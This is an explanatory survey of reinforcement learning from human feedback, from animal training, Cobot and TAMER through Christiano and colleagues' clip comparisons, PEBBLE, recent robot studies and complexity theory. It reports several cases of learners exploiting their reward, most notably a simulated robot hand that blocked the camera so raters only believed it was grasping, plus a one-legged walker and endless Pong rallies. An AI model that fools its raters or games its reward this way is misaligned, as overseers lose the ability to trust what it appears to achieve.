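Animal training partly tests this explanation, with mixed results. Dogs, rats and pigeons can learn long sequences of actions from human trainers, so a learner that can't read minds can still benefit from rewards. In the wild, the missing factor may be a teacher that can plan the rewards. This is compatible with Ho and MacGlashan's account, which also stresses that shaping requires a lot of planning, but it puts the main limit on the teacher rather than the learner.

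The cowbird's wing stroke, which Ho and MacGlashan consider the closest case to true coaching, fits better. A male only has to choose among a few songs, so there is no long sequence to teach and no reward cycle to exploit. But if simple choices are easy to teach by reward and punishment, animals should also often teach their young which foods to avoid. The evidence that they do is mostly anecdotal, such as a report of a baboon that threatened younger ones when they tried to eat poisoned fruit. The difficulty of inferring a teacher's intentions can't explain why such simple lessons are rare.

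This kind of teaching may also be more common than it seems. West and King missed the wing stroke when they watched live, and Ho and MacGlashan acknowledge that researchers may lack the tools to detect such teaching.

### Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen

Cobot, a software character in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, was an early program that learned from many people at once. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that it received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months. That is about 12 per person and 21 per day, so no single user had to spend much time training it.

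People often stop giving feedback once a program behaves well, as Ho and colleagues illustrate with Cobot. A reward-maximising program can treat this silence as a drop in reward. Suppose its estimate of the reward for an action starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards the reward received after each attempt. If silence counts as zero reward, the estimate falls to about 0.35 after ten silent attempts. The program may then abandon the action, although the users were satisfied with it. TAMER avoids this error by not updating when the trainer presses nothing.

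Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found another mismatch in Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated cooking task. Their trainers often used rewards to comment on what the learner should do next rather than on what it had just done. For example, a trainer might reward the learner as it turns towards a bowl, meaning "yes, pick that up". A standard program credits the turn or whatever came before it, so the reward is attached to the wrong action even though the trainer's judgment is sound.

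### Short horizons and tasks that start again

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone study reward cycles in programs that learned from human trainers. They call these cycles "positive circuits" and trace them to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback. If most steps earn praise, reaching the goal reduces a program's total reward because the praise then stops.

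One remedy is to lower γ so that the learner gives less weight to future reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that everyone who had built programs that learn from human reward had done this to some degree, although nobody had pointed out the pattern. Programmers rarely set γ below 0.9 when the reward comes from the task itself, but Cobot used 0.7, Sophie's Kitchen used 0.75, and TAMER uses 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its full value. With γ at 0.7 or 0.75, the dog in the pacing example would go into the house.

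A short-sighted learner needs more labels and more of the trainer's time than a far-sighted one. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) write in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the trainer has to "micromanage" the program. With γ = 0, treats at the house teach the dog only the last step, so the owner must also label the steps that lead there. A far-sighted learner could work out the route from the treats alone.

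Knox and Stone's other remedy keeps the dog far-sighted but changes the task so that it never ends. Suppose entering the house puts the dog straight back at the start of the path, so that going in no longer cuts off future praise. Each trip earns 2.5 in four steps, or 0.625 per step, while pacing earns 0.25 per step. With γ = 0.9, a dog next to the house can expect 6.5 from making trips forever and only 2.4 from pacing, so it goes in.

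This worked in several of Knox and Stone's user studies. Their program VI-TAMER learns a model of the trainer's feedback and uses it to plan far ahead. It was the first program to learn successfully from human reward while giving real weight to the distant future. But VI-TAMER recalculates the value of every state in turn, which is feasible only in small tasks. When Knox and Stone had it update nearby states more often than distant ones, people's positive bias caused problems again, even in tasks that never ended.

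### Feedback that depends on the learner

The action-signalling dog and TAMER both rely on the assumption that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback every time. Praise faded in the longer dog experiment, which suggests that this assumption is wrong. A teacher may be pleased when a beginner takes a correct step but barely react when an expert does.

COACH, a method that James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds this in by treating feedback as a judgment relative to the learner's current policy. In reinforcement learning terms, the feedback estimates the *advantage* of an action:

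A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return expected after taking the action, and V(s) is the return expected from the learner's usual behavior. Suppose an action leads to a return of 5. For a beginner who usually gets 2 from that position, the advantage is 3, so the teacher should praise it enthusiastically. For an expert who already gets 5, the advantage is 0, so the teacher should stay silent. An action that leads to a return of 3 has an advantage of 1 for the beginner and −2 for the expert, so the beginner's teacher should praise it and the expert's teacher should criticize it.

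On this view, Cobot's users were not neglecting it when they went quiet. But bored users would also go quiet, so we can't conclude from fading praise alone that people judge actions this way.

Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, provide evidence against boredom as the explanation. They asked 243 people to guide a learner to one of 64 objects, which differed in six features, such as colour and shape, each with two options. Each person knew the target but could only rate each of the learner's choices on a five-point scale from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (+2).

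The learner was a program whose choices were fixed in advance. Its first choice shared no features with the target, its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. The fourth also had two features right, but which two depended on the group.

| Correct features in the fourth choice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Shape, plus one new feature | −0.27 |
| Colour, plus one new feature | −0.93 |
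| Two new features | −1.32 |

All three choices were equally close to the target and worth the same number of points. If people rated only closeness or points, the average ratings would have been about equal. If they mainly wanted to confirm new discoveries, the learner with two new features would have received the highest rating, but it received the lowest.

Sarin and Cushman think that teachers first try to establish common ground. The learner had chosen the right shape twice in a row, so the teacher could reasonably believe it had understood the shape. When it abandoned both shape and colour, that progress seemed lost. Teachers can't see what a learner believes, so they may prefer to establish one point of agreement before moving on.

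The comparison rests on a single choice in an artificial task, but the differences are large. They also make it harder to say what counts as a rater's error. Much of the gap between −0.27 and −1.32 may be a consistent response to what the learner did earlier. A reward model given only the chosen object, without that history, would have to treat the gap as noise or as a preference for certain features.

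## Simulated robots and Atari games learned from comparisons of video clips

People who trained Tetris programs and virtual dogs watched nearly every move the learner made. Nobody can do that when a program needs hundreds of hours of practice, as it does to learn early Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare a small sample of short video clips and fitted a reward model to their answers. The model then supplied the reward for everything the people had not seen.

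### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run side by side:

1. The program plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the program's behaviour and shows them to a rater, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
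3. The system refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the program carries on with the new model.

The program never receives the true score. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They also stopped the simulator from ending an episode when a robot fell over, because a learner can infer a good deal from when an episode stops. (The corridor of ten choices left out the same clue.)

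The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to each step. To connect these numbers to the raters' choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. Elo ratings in chess follow the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

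Suppose the model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The predicted chance that the rater chooses A is then 0.73. To fit the network, the system adjusts it to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the labels:

loss = −Σ [y·ln P(A preferred) + (1 − y)·ln P(B preferred)]

where y is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. The system discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, choosing A adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing B adds 1.31. The unexpected answer also pushes the two totals 2.7 times as hard as the expected one, lowering A's and raising B's.

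Each label covers a whole clip, which is 25 steps in the Atari games, and doesn't show which step made the clip better. Over many comparisons, the reward model learns to predict higher rewards for moments that keep appearing in preferred clips. The rater therefore does part of the credit assignment by judging a second or two of behaviour, the reward model does some more within the clip, and the reinforcement learning algorithm does the rest.

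The formula has a weakness when the two totals are far apart. If clip A leads by 10, the predicted chance of choosing B is about 1 in 22,000, but real raters occasionally press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time:

P′ = 0.9·P + 0.05

The chance of choosing B can then never fall below 5%. An accidental click adds 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it distorts the model much less.

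The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it, which may be wrong. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a door. One clip shows it walking towards the door and another shows it walking away. It doesn't reach the door in either clip, so the totals are equal, yet most people would surely prefer the first. An alternative model assumes that people judge by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned to judge by one rule or the other and then compared 50 pairs of clips. Reward models learned from the labels of people trained in regret produced near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from a control group's labels. Training people to add up rewards gave comparatively poor results.

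### Raters who improved on the built-in reward

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged "Hopper" or a four-legged "Ant" move to the right. In most of them, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied 700 labels per task. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with 350, 700 or 1,400 *synthetic* labels, which come from a script that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. They trained other agents with ordinary reinforcement learning from the true reward.

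With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though those labels contain no information beyond the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes the task easier to learn.

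Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 perfect synthetic ones. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers ran each task only once with human labels but averaged five runs with synthetic ones. In addition, an author did the labelling for two of the tasks.

On Ant, the human labels worked clearly better than the synthetic ones. The researchers had told the raters to judge first whether the robot was standing upright and only then how fast it moved. The built-in reward also included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The gain therefore came as much from a well-chosen written rule as from the raters' own judgment. The instructions for the other robots were similarly specific. For the Hopper, raters had to check how far its centre moved to the right and use its height to break near-ties.

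The seven Atari games were harder. People supplied 5,500 labels for each game after playing it for five minutes. On Beam Rider and Pong, learning from only 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched learning from the true score. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, synthetic labels eventually reached that level but more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never did. Human labels usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues list three possible reasons: raters made mistakes, different contractors applied different standards, and contractors worked in bursts, so that many labels came from the same stage of training.

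In the racing game Enduro, a program that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it gets almost no points to learn from. Synthetic labels have the same problem, because the script records a tie when neither clip contains any points. People tended to prefer the clip with more progress towards overtaking, and a program trained on their choices learned to overtake from this partial credit. It outscored the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's points, though another standard algorithm, DQN, had reached a similar level from the points alone.

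In Q\*bert, by contrast, human labels worked less well than synthetic ones. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, and the program trained with human labels never got past the first level. Synthetic labels eventually worked, so comparisons could in principle teach the game. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of Q\*bert may be confusing. A rater who sees less than two seconds of play may not be able to tell whether a hop is useful or about to end in a fall.

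### Labels, environment steps and hours

The counts for one Atari game with human labels come out very differently from each other.

| What one counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Environment steps | 50 million |
| Length of that play at normal speed | about 930 hours |
| Labels | 5,500 |
| Steps shown to raters, at 50 per label | 275,000 |
| Human time | about 5 hours |
| Cost of computing | about $25 |
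| Cost of labour at the US minimum wage | about $36 |

Christiano and colleagues state in their conference abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the program's interactions. The figure depends on whether one counts labels or the steps shown in the clips. There was one label for every 9,100 steps, but the clips contained one step in every 182.

The number of environment steps didn't fall similarly. The program needed only 5,500 labels to learn roughly what the reward was, but it still had to play for 50 million steps to learn how to obtain it. Steps in a simulator are cheap, and since computing already cost about as much as labour, Christiano and colleagues saw little to gain from cutting the number of labels further. The costs would be different for a physical robot that had to practise for 930 hours.

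The method is most useful where no score exists. The researchers taught the Hopper to do backflips with 900 labels of their own. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's account of the project, this took under an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. Writing a reward function for a backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The researchers also taught a program to drive level with the other cars in Enduro, which would lower its score in the game.

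### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels, to see which parts mattered. The most striking failure came when they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the program then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

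The labels were all correct, but they covered only early play. An untrained player mostly misses the ball, so early clips probably contain many lost points and few good attacking shots. A reward model fitted to them can learn that missing is bad without learning much about scoring. A program that returns every ball forever then earns close to the highest predicted reward, and no new comparisons are collected to correct the reward model.

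The full method avoids this by asking for labels throughout training, though less and less often. For Atari, it starts with 500 comparisons of random play. It also fits the reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels, so that the program's current behaviour gets enough weight. A rater's five hours of work therefore have to be spread over the run, which is less convenient than doing all the labelling in advance.

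The other tests bear on how to spend a rater's time:

- **Clip length.** Comparisons of single steps were much less useful than comparisons of clips in the robotics tasks. Raters needed a moment to understand the situation even in a very short clip, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the length at which this growth began.
- **Comparisons or scores.** In the robotics tasks, fitting the model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true total for each clip, because the totals varied so widely in scale. In the Atari games neither was consistently better. (Theorists have since compared the cost of the two kinds of feedback formally.)
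- **Choice of clips.** The system trains three reward models and shows raters the pairs on which they disagree most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### A hand that only appeared to grasp

Stale labels are accurate judgments of a program's earlier behaviour, but raters can also misjudge its current behaviour. In an example from OpenAI's account, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object in the video.

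As with von Osten's horse, people gave the trick the same approval as the real skill, so more labels of the same kind would not have exposed it. Assuming that 10% of answers are random does not help either, because that allows for scattered mistakes, and these errors were all in the same direction. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

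### From 900 labels to 50

Over the next few years, researchers mainly tried to reduce the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn from fresh experience and then discard it, because old rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept all the experience and recalculated the reward for every stored step whenever the reward model changed, which takes computing time but no human time.

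Their other change concerned the first clips. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person has little reason to prefer one twitch to another. PEBBLE therefore lets the program explore before anyone labels anything, and rewards it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

exploration reward = log(distance to the *k*-th nearest state visited so far)

This is a form of intrinsic motivation, like the learning progress that drove the robot dog on its play mat. After about 10,000 steps, the rater has a variety of movements to compare.

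With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer algorithm and gave it up to 2,100 labels, but it still did worse than that newer algorithm trained on the true reward. Acting as raters themselves, the researchers then taught the Hopper a backflip with 50 labels, compared with 900 in 2017. A backflip has no score, so the two results can only be compared by watching them.

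One environmental reward was also faulty. A simulated two-legged walker trained on it got the maximum score while using only one leg. Another walker used both legs after 200 human labels. A person sees at once that hopping on one leg isn't walking, but the reward didn't require the walker to use both.

### Simulated raters who make mistakes

Most of these results came from a script that never errs. The three researchers, together with Anca Dragan, tried to make such tests more realistic (Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*). They gave the scripted rater one of five imperfections at a time:

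| Simulated rater | How it differs from a perfect one |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs more often on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer when both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Calls a tie when the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The short-sighted rater multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts for 0.6% as much as the last.

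PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method both did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often badly with the noisy and mistaken raters. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, labels from the raters who skipped pairs or were undecided were more useful than perfect ones. When raters must choose between two nearly equal clips, the reward model probably learns differences that don't matter. Asking about pairs on which the reward models disagreed also worked better on this task than asking about random pairs, unlike in some of the 2017 tests.

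These simulated raters are a harder test than a scripted rater that never makes mistakes, but apart from short-sightedness, their errors are random. They leave out the kind of mistake that the robot hand caused, in which a rater misreads the camera angle or rewards behaviour that only looks successful.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, found another way to use unlabelled experience. Before the reward model learns from comparisons, part of it learns to predict the state that follows each action. Every step the program has taken can be used for this training. The model then represents states and actions that lead to similar outcomes in similar ways, so it can generalise from one label to more of them.

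The results below give performance during training as a fraction of what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward. All the labels are synthetic, and the last column shows the better of two versions of the method.

| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | With next-state prediction, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
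| Running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Metcalf and colleagues describe this as the same performance with a tenth of the labels. On average, this held for four-legged walking, but results fell somewhat short of it in the other two tasks. The gains were smaller when a robot arm had to handle objects, where successive scenes look much alike. With 2,500 labels, performance at pressing a button improved from 0.37 to 0.49, and one version of the method failed completely on the handling tasks.

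### Real raters in 2025 and 2026

Most robotics research on human preferences still uses scripted raters, which apply a known reward function, in place of people because of the cost, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, simulates users with different tastes and alters 16% or 28% of their labels, following the B-Pref approach. Ji and Chen instead collected live ratings from fifty people and turned them into comparisons.

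Some recent savings are large but may not reduce human effort. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, aim a robot's questions at the features that its earlier lessons covered poorly, and explain to the person what to look for. With few questions, this targeting improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard way of choosing questions, but the test was in simulation, which can't show whether the explanations help a person. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, let a model that matches images to text label the easy pairs and sent only the uncertain ones to an "oracle", which they define as either a person or a larger AI model. This cut oracle answers by 50–80% compared with PEBBLE, but the saving isn't necessarily in human time.

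*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human and scripted raters by training the same method on labels from each, using seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. The human labels for the four object-handling sets came from four people with no background in robotics. The average score was 78.6 with the script and 75.5 with people. The gap was small or absent in five of the seven sets, but in one walking task the score fell from 108.1 with the script to 90.8 with people. These results suggest that scripts are a reasonable stand-in for people on simple tasks with a clear goal, at least when all the behaviour is recorded in advance and the learner cannot find ways to fool the raters.

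In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers taught a simulated arm to open a window with 400 labels. The method started from a rough reward the researchers had written and used the labels to correct it. It learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see each clip's total reward on screen while they chose, so their labels weren't purely their own opinion.

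In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence from real people and a real robot arm. They think it is often a mistake to ask raters which attempt is better overall. In one task, the arm must use a spatula to move toast from a tray to a plate. It might deliver the toast but grip it with its fingers in one attempt, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Raters will disagree about which attempt is better, and a reward model has to treat their disagreement as noise.

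Their raters instead name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or care, and compare the two attempts on each one. The reward model takes the quality's name as an extra input and scores each quality separately. Across four tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, this method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method. The alternatives included a single overall comparison and learning only from success or failure. Robots that learned only from success or failure put the plates in the right places but often dropped them, because the reward didn't distinguish placing a plate carefully from dropping it.

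For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and made 1,477 judgments, about five per pair. Torne and colleagues found that each judgment took about 50% less time than a single overall comparison, because people watch the videos once and then answer several questions. Each pair therefore took about two and a half times as long as a single overall comparison, so the total labeling time was more than 295 overall comparisons would take but less than 1,477 would.

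The raters' standards also changed. While the robot was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether it made each fold. Once it did so reliably, they began to look at wrinkles and alignment. Labels from the first round would not have covered wrinkles, which is another reason to keep collecting labels as the learner improves.

Comparisons aren't always better than scalar ratings. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to peel vegetables from 50 to 200 human demonstrations, then refined it with scalar ratings from one expert. The expert rated peel thickness in six categories for every half second of video and scored each stroke as a whole. Using a single rater and a fixed written standard avoids most of the drift that makes ratings unreliable. The refinement improved performance by up to 40%, though the evaluations used only five trials each.

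A reward model can also learn from automatically generated comparisons. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, collected more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. They automatically ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, an attempt at the right task above an attempt at a different one, and a video played forwards above the same video with part of it rewound. People supplied the demonstrations but did not have to compare clips. In a smaller test, with a version trained on only a few thousand simulated recordings, learning two new simulated tasks took a quarter to a half as many environment steps as with a reward for success alone.

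Liang and colleagues used the full model, trained on the whole collection, to improve a real robot arm that already succeeded at its task 20% of the time. After 10,000 steps, which took at most 45 minutes, it succeeded 85% of the time. With an earlier automatic reward model, the arm reached only 55%, because that model often assigned the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The Atari programs needed 50 million steps, but the arm started from a policy trained on a large collection of other people's demonstrations. Someone also had to put the objects back after every attempt.

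## A proof that comparisons can cost little more than rewards

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) compares reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with learning from rewards. It proves that for a wide range of problems, learning from comparisons needs no more environment steps, and the number of comparisons can stay moderate, even though a comparison carries less information than a score.

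In their setting, every run τ (the states and actions of one episode) has a hidden reward r\*(τ). The learner can act in the environment but never sees this reward. It can only show a rater two runs that it has really carried out, and the rater prefers the first with probability

σ(r\*(τ₁) − r\*(τ₂))

where σ is the choice rule, such as the Bradley-Terry formula. The aim is a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Wang and colleagues count environment interactions and comparisons separately.

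### From choices to approximate rewards

The Preference-to-Reward Interface connects the rater to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from numerical rewards. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions, which at first contains every function the designer considers possible.

1. The program carries out one run at random, τ₀, and keeps it as a fixed standard.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new run τ, the interface checks how much better than τ₀ each candidate rates it. If the candidates nearly agree, the interface returns one of their answers without consulting the rater.
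3. If they disagree, the rater compares τ with τ₀ *m* times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 73% means that τ is worth 1 more than τ₀, and 88% means 2 more. The interface returns this estimate, stores it, and discards the candidates that fit the stored estimates badly.

Measuring everything from τ₀ shifts all rewards by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward is *a* points per parcel plus *b* points per collision, with *a* and *b* unknown. One run delivers one more parcel than τ₀ with the same number of collisions, and repeated comparisons estimate that its reward is 1 point higher. Another run delivers the same number of parcels as τ₀ but has one extra collision, and its reward is estimated to be 2 points lower. The interface can then calculate that three extra parcels and one extra collision are worth 3 − 2 = 1. The rater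 doesn't need to make any more comparisons, even though the robot may need another million episodes to learn to drive.

The number of comparisons therefore depends on how complicated the reward might be. Wang and colleagues measure this by the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest series of runs in which each run's reward can't be predicted from the rewards of the earlier ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the eluder dimension is about the number of features.

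### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the interface and the algorithm together find a policy within ε of the best, using

environment samples: C(ε, δ)

comparisons: about d² / (α² · g(ε)²)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The symbols mean the following:

- C(ε, δ) is the number of samples the same algorithm needs, with failure probability δ, when it sees rewards.
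- g(ε) is the error the algorithm tolerates. It must still succeed if every reward is wrong by up to this amount.
- d is the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards, after allowing for a constant shift.
- α is the smallest slope of σ over all the reward gaps that can occur.

One factor of d comes from the number of runs that need comparing, and the rest comes from *m*, the number of times the rater must compare each one.

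Two more obvious methods don't keep both labelling and experience low. If the rater judges every episode, the number of labels grows with the algorithm's experience. Learning the whole reward function before solving the task requires informative runs, and finding them can be as hard as the original problem. The interface gets those runs from the algorithm's own exploration.

The number of comparisons is independent of C only if the algorithm tolerates a reasonable error. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm robust, but the tolerance may then be as small as 1/C, in which case the number of comparisons includes a factor of C².

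Even in favourable cases, comparisons can outnumber episodes. In a small problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, one standard algorithm needs about H³SA/ε² episodes, and the interface adds about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the second bound is at least 160 times the first. Both are upper bounds with unstated constants, so the actual numbers may differ a good deal. Still, the theorem only rules out extra environment steps, and the rater may need to spend much more time making comparisons.

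In a version built into one algorithm, the number of comparisons grows linearly with d instead of cubically, but it also depends on how hard the environment itself is to learn.

### Raters who make too few mistakes

Wang and colleagues also proved that comparisons can fail to identify the best policy, no matter how many the learner collects. In both of their examples, the learner chooses between getting the middle of three outcomes for certain and gambling on the best or the worst.

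In the first, the learner doesn't know σ. Raters prefer best to middle 70% of the time, middle to worst 80%, and best to worst 90.3%. The Bradley-Terry formula explains this with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different choice rule explains it equally well with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. If the gamble gives the best outcome with probability 0.61, it is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the first explanation and slightly better under the second. (Wang and colleagues print the gamble's probabilities the other way round, which would make the middle outcome better under both.)

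In the second example, the rater always chooses the better outcome, so the learner finds out the order of the outcomes but not how far apart their rewards are. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the answers, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. But an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worse than the middle outcome under the first set and better under the second. Occasional "wrong" answers would help here, because their frequency shows how close two outcomes are. Accurate comparisons were enough in the corridor of ten choices because each turn there had only one possible result.

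### Preferences that no reward can represent

Suppose raters prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. No reward can reproduce this, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. Instead of the best policy, Wang and colleagues look for the *von Neumann winner*, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In this example, it picks each plan a third of the time.

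To find it, they let two copies of the learner compete. After each pair of runs, the copy whose run the rater prefers gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. If the rater cares only about the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, each copy can use an existing algorithm for rewards that change unpredictably. In small problems this takes about S²AH³/ε² episodes and the same number of comparisons. Every pair of runs now needs a label, which removes the interface's main saving. But the bound no longer depends on the slope α, because the learner never has to convert a win rate into a reward gap.

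Even when a reward exists, finding the von Neumann winner can conflict with maximizing average reward. In the first three-outcome example, the gamble beats the middle outcome with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505, so it is the von Neumann winner, but its average reward under the Bradley-Terry model is lower than the middle outcome's.

### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

The slope of σ shows how much the win rate changes when the reward gap changes slightly. On the Bradley-Terry curve, the slope is 0.25 for two runs with equal reward and about 0.0066 at a gap of 5. The last column below shows roughly how many independent comparisons are needed to measure a gap with a standard error of 0.1.

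| Reward gap | Win rate of the better run | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2,200,000 |

Increasing a run's lead from 5 points to 6 raises its win rate only from 99.3% to 99.8%. A rater would have to make hundreds of comparisons before the difference showed up.

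The theorem's bound contains 1/α², which rises from 16 at a gap of 0, where the slope is 0.25, to about 22,600 at a gap of 5. That is a 1,400-fold increase, compared with about 38-fold in the table. The bound grows faster because the proof doesn't take into account that nearly unanimous answers also vary less by chance. Either way, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the largest gap. This is a particular problem for the interface because it compares every run with τ₀, which came from a random policy, so the result of nearly every comparison becomes predictable as the learner improves.

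The method in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) is different but has the same difficulty. The program first collects varied runs, and people then label them all in one batch, so no rater has to wait for the program. The number of labels doesn't depend on the number of states. It grows with κ²d²/ε², where d is now the number of reward features and κ is the largest value of 1/slope.

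To reduce κ, the paper suggests comparing two actions in the same situation instead of two whole runs. The rater judges each action by its advantage under the *best* policy, which is how much the action loses if the learner plays perfectly afterwards. In a task with 100 steps and up to one point per step, whole runs can differ by 100 points. If a single bad action never loses more than 2 points, because the learner can recover, 1/slope is at most about 9.5. But this leaves the credit assignment to the rater, who has to know what perfect play would achieve from each position.

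### Comparing with a better opponent

Recent work mostly tries to compare options with similar rewards. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a policy to beat a fixed opponent, make the result the next opponent, and repeat. Training against an opponent that is far behind can still improve the policy by a constant amount, so the number of rounds only has to match the reward range R. Their bound on the number of samples grows with R⁷ and is the first that is polynomial in R rather than exponential.

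R⁷ is still large and exceeds e^R until R is about 21, so the advantage is clearest for very wide ranges. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a reward model supplied the labels. After three rounds, the new method scored 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two competing methods. This supports the idea about opponents, but the practical gain was small.

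Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some earlier methods can actually need exponentially many rounds, so their exponential bounds are not just a weakness of the proofs. In one example there are three possible answers, one worth 1 point and two worth nothing. Because it is still uncertain how the worthless answers compare with the good one, a method called VPO keeps trying them, but it compares them with each other instead of with the good one. With probability at least 0.16, this continues for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range divided by β, the weight on staying close to the original policy. If that ratio is 10, this means about 11,000 rounds.

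A learner that compares every answer with a fixed opponent can't tell which of two good answers is better if both nearly always beat that opponent, even if they differ by 2 points. Li and Yan therefore compare answers from the current policy with answers from the previous one. Their bound on the learner's total regret (its shortfall from the best policy) over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). This is faster than the usual √T when β is above zero, but the bound depends only polynomially on everything else. Their proof covers only *bandit* problems, in which each choice gets immediate feedback and has no later consequences.

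Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, get the √T rate with a better constant. Their algorithm chooses both options together, favouring pairs that look good but whose difference is uncertain. As it learns, it increasingly compares the best options with each other, where the slope is 0.25. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, the regret is about

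2d√T + κd³

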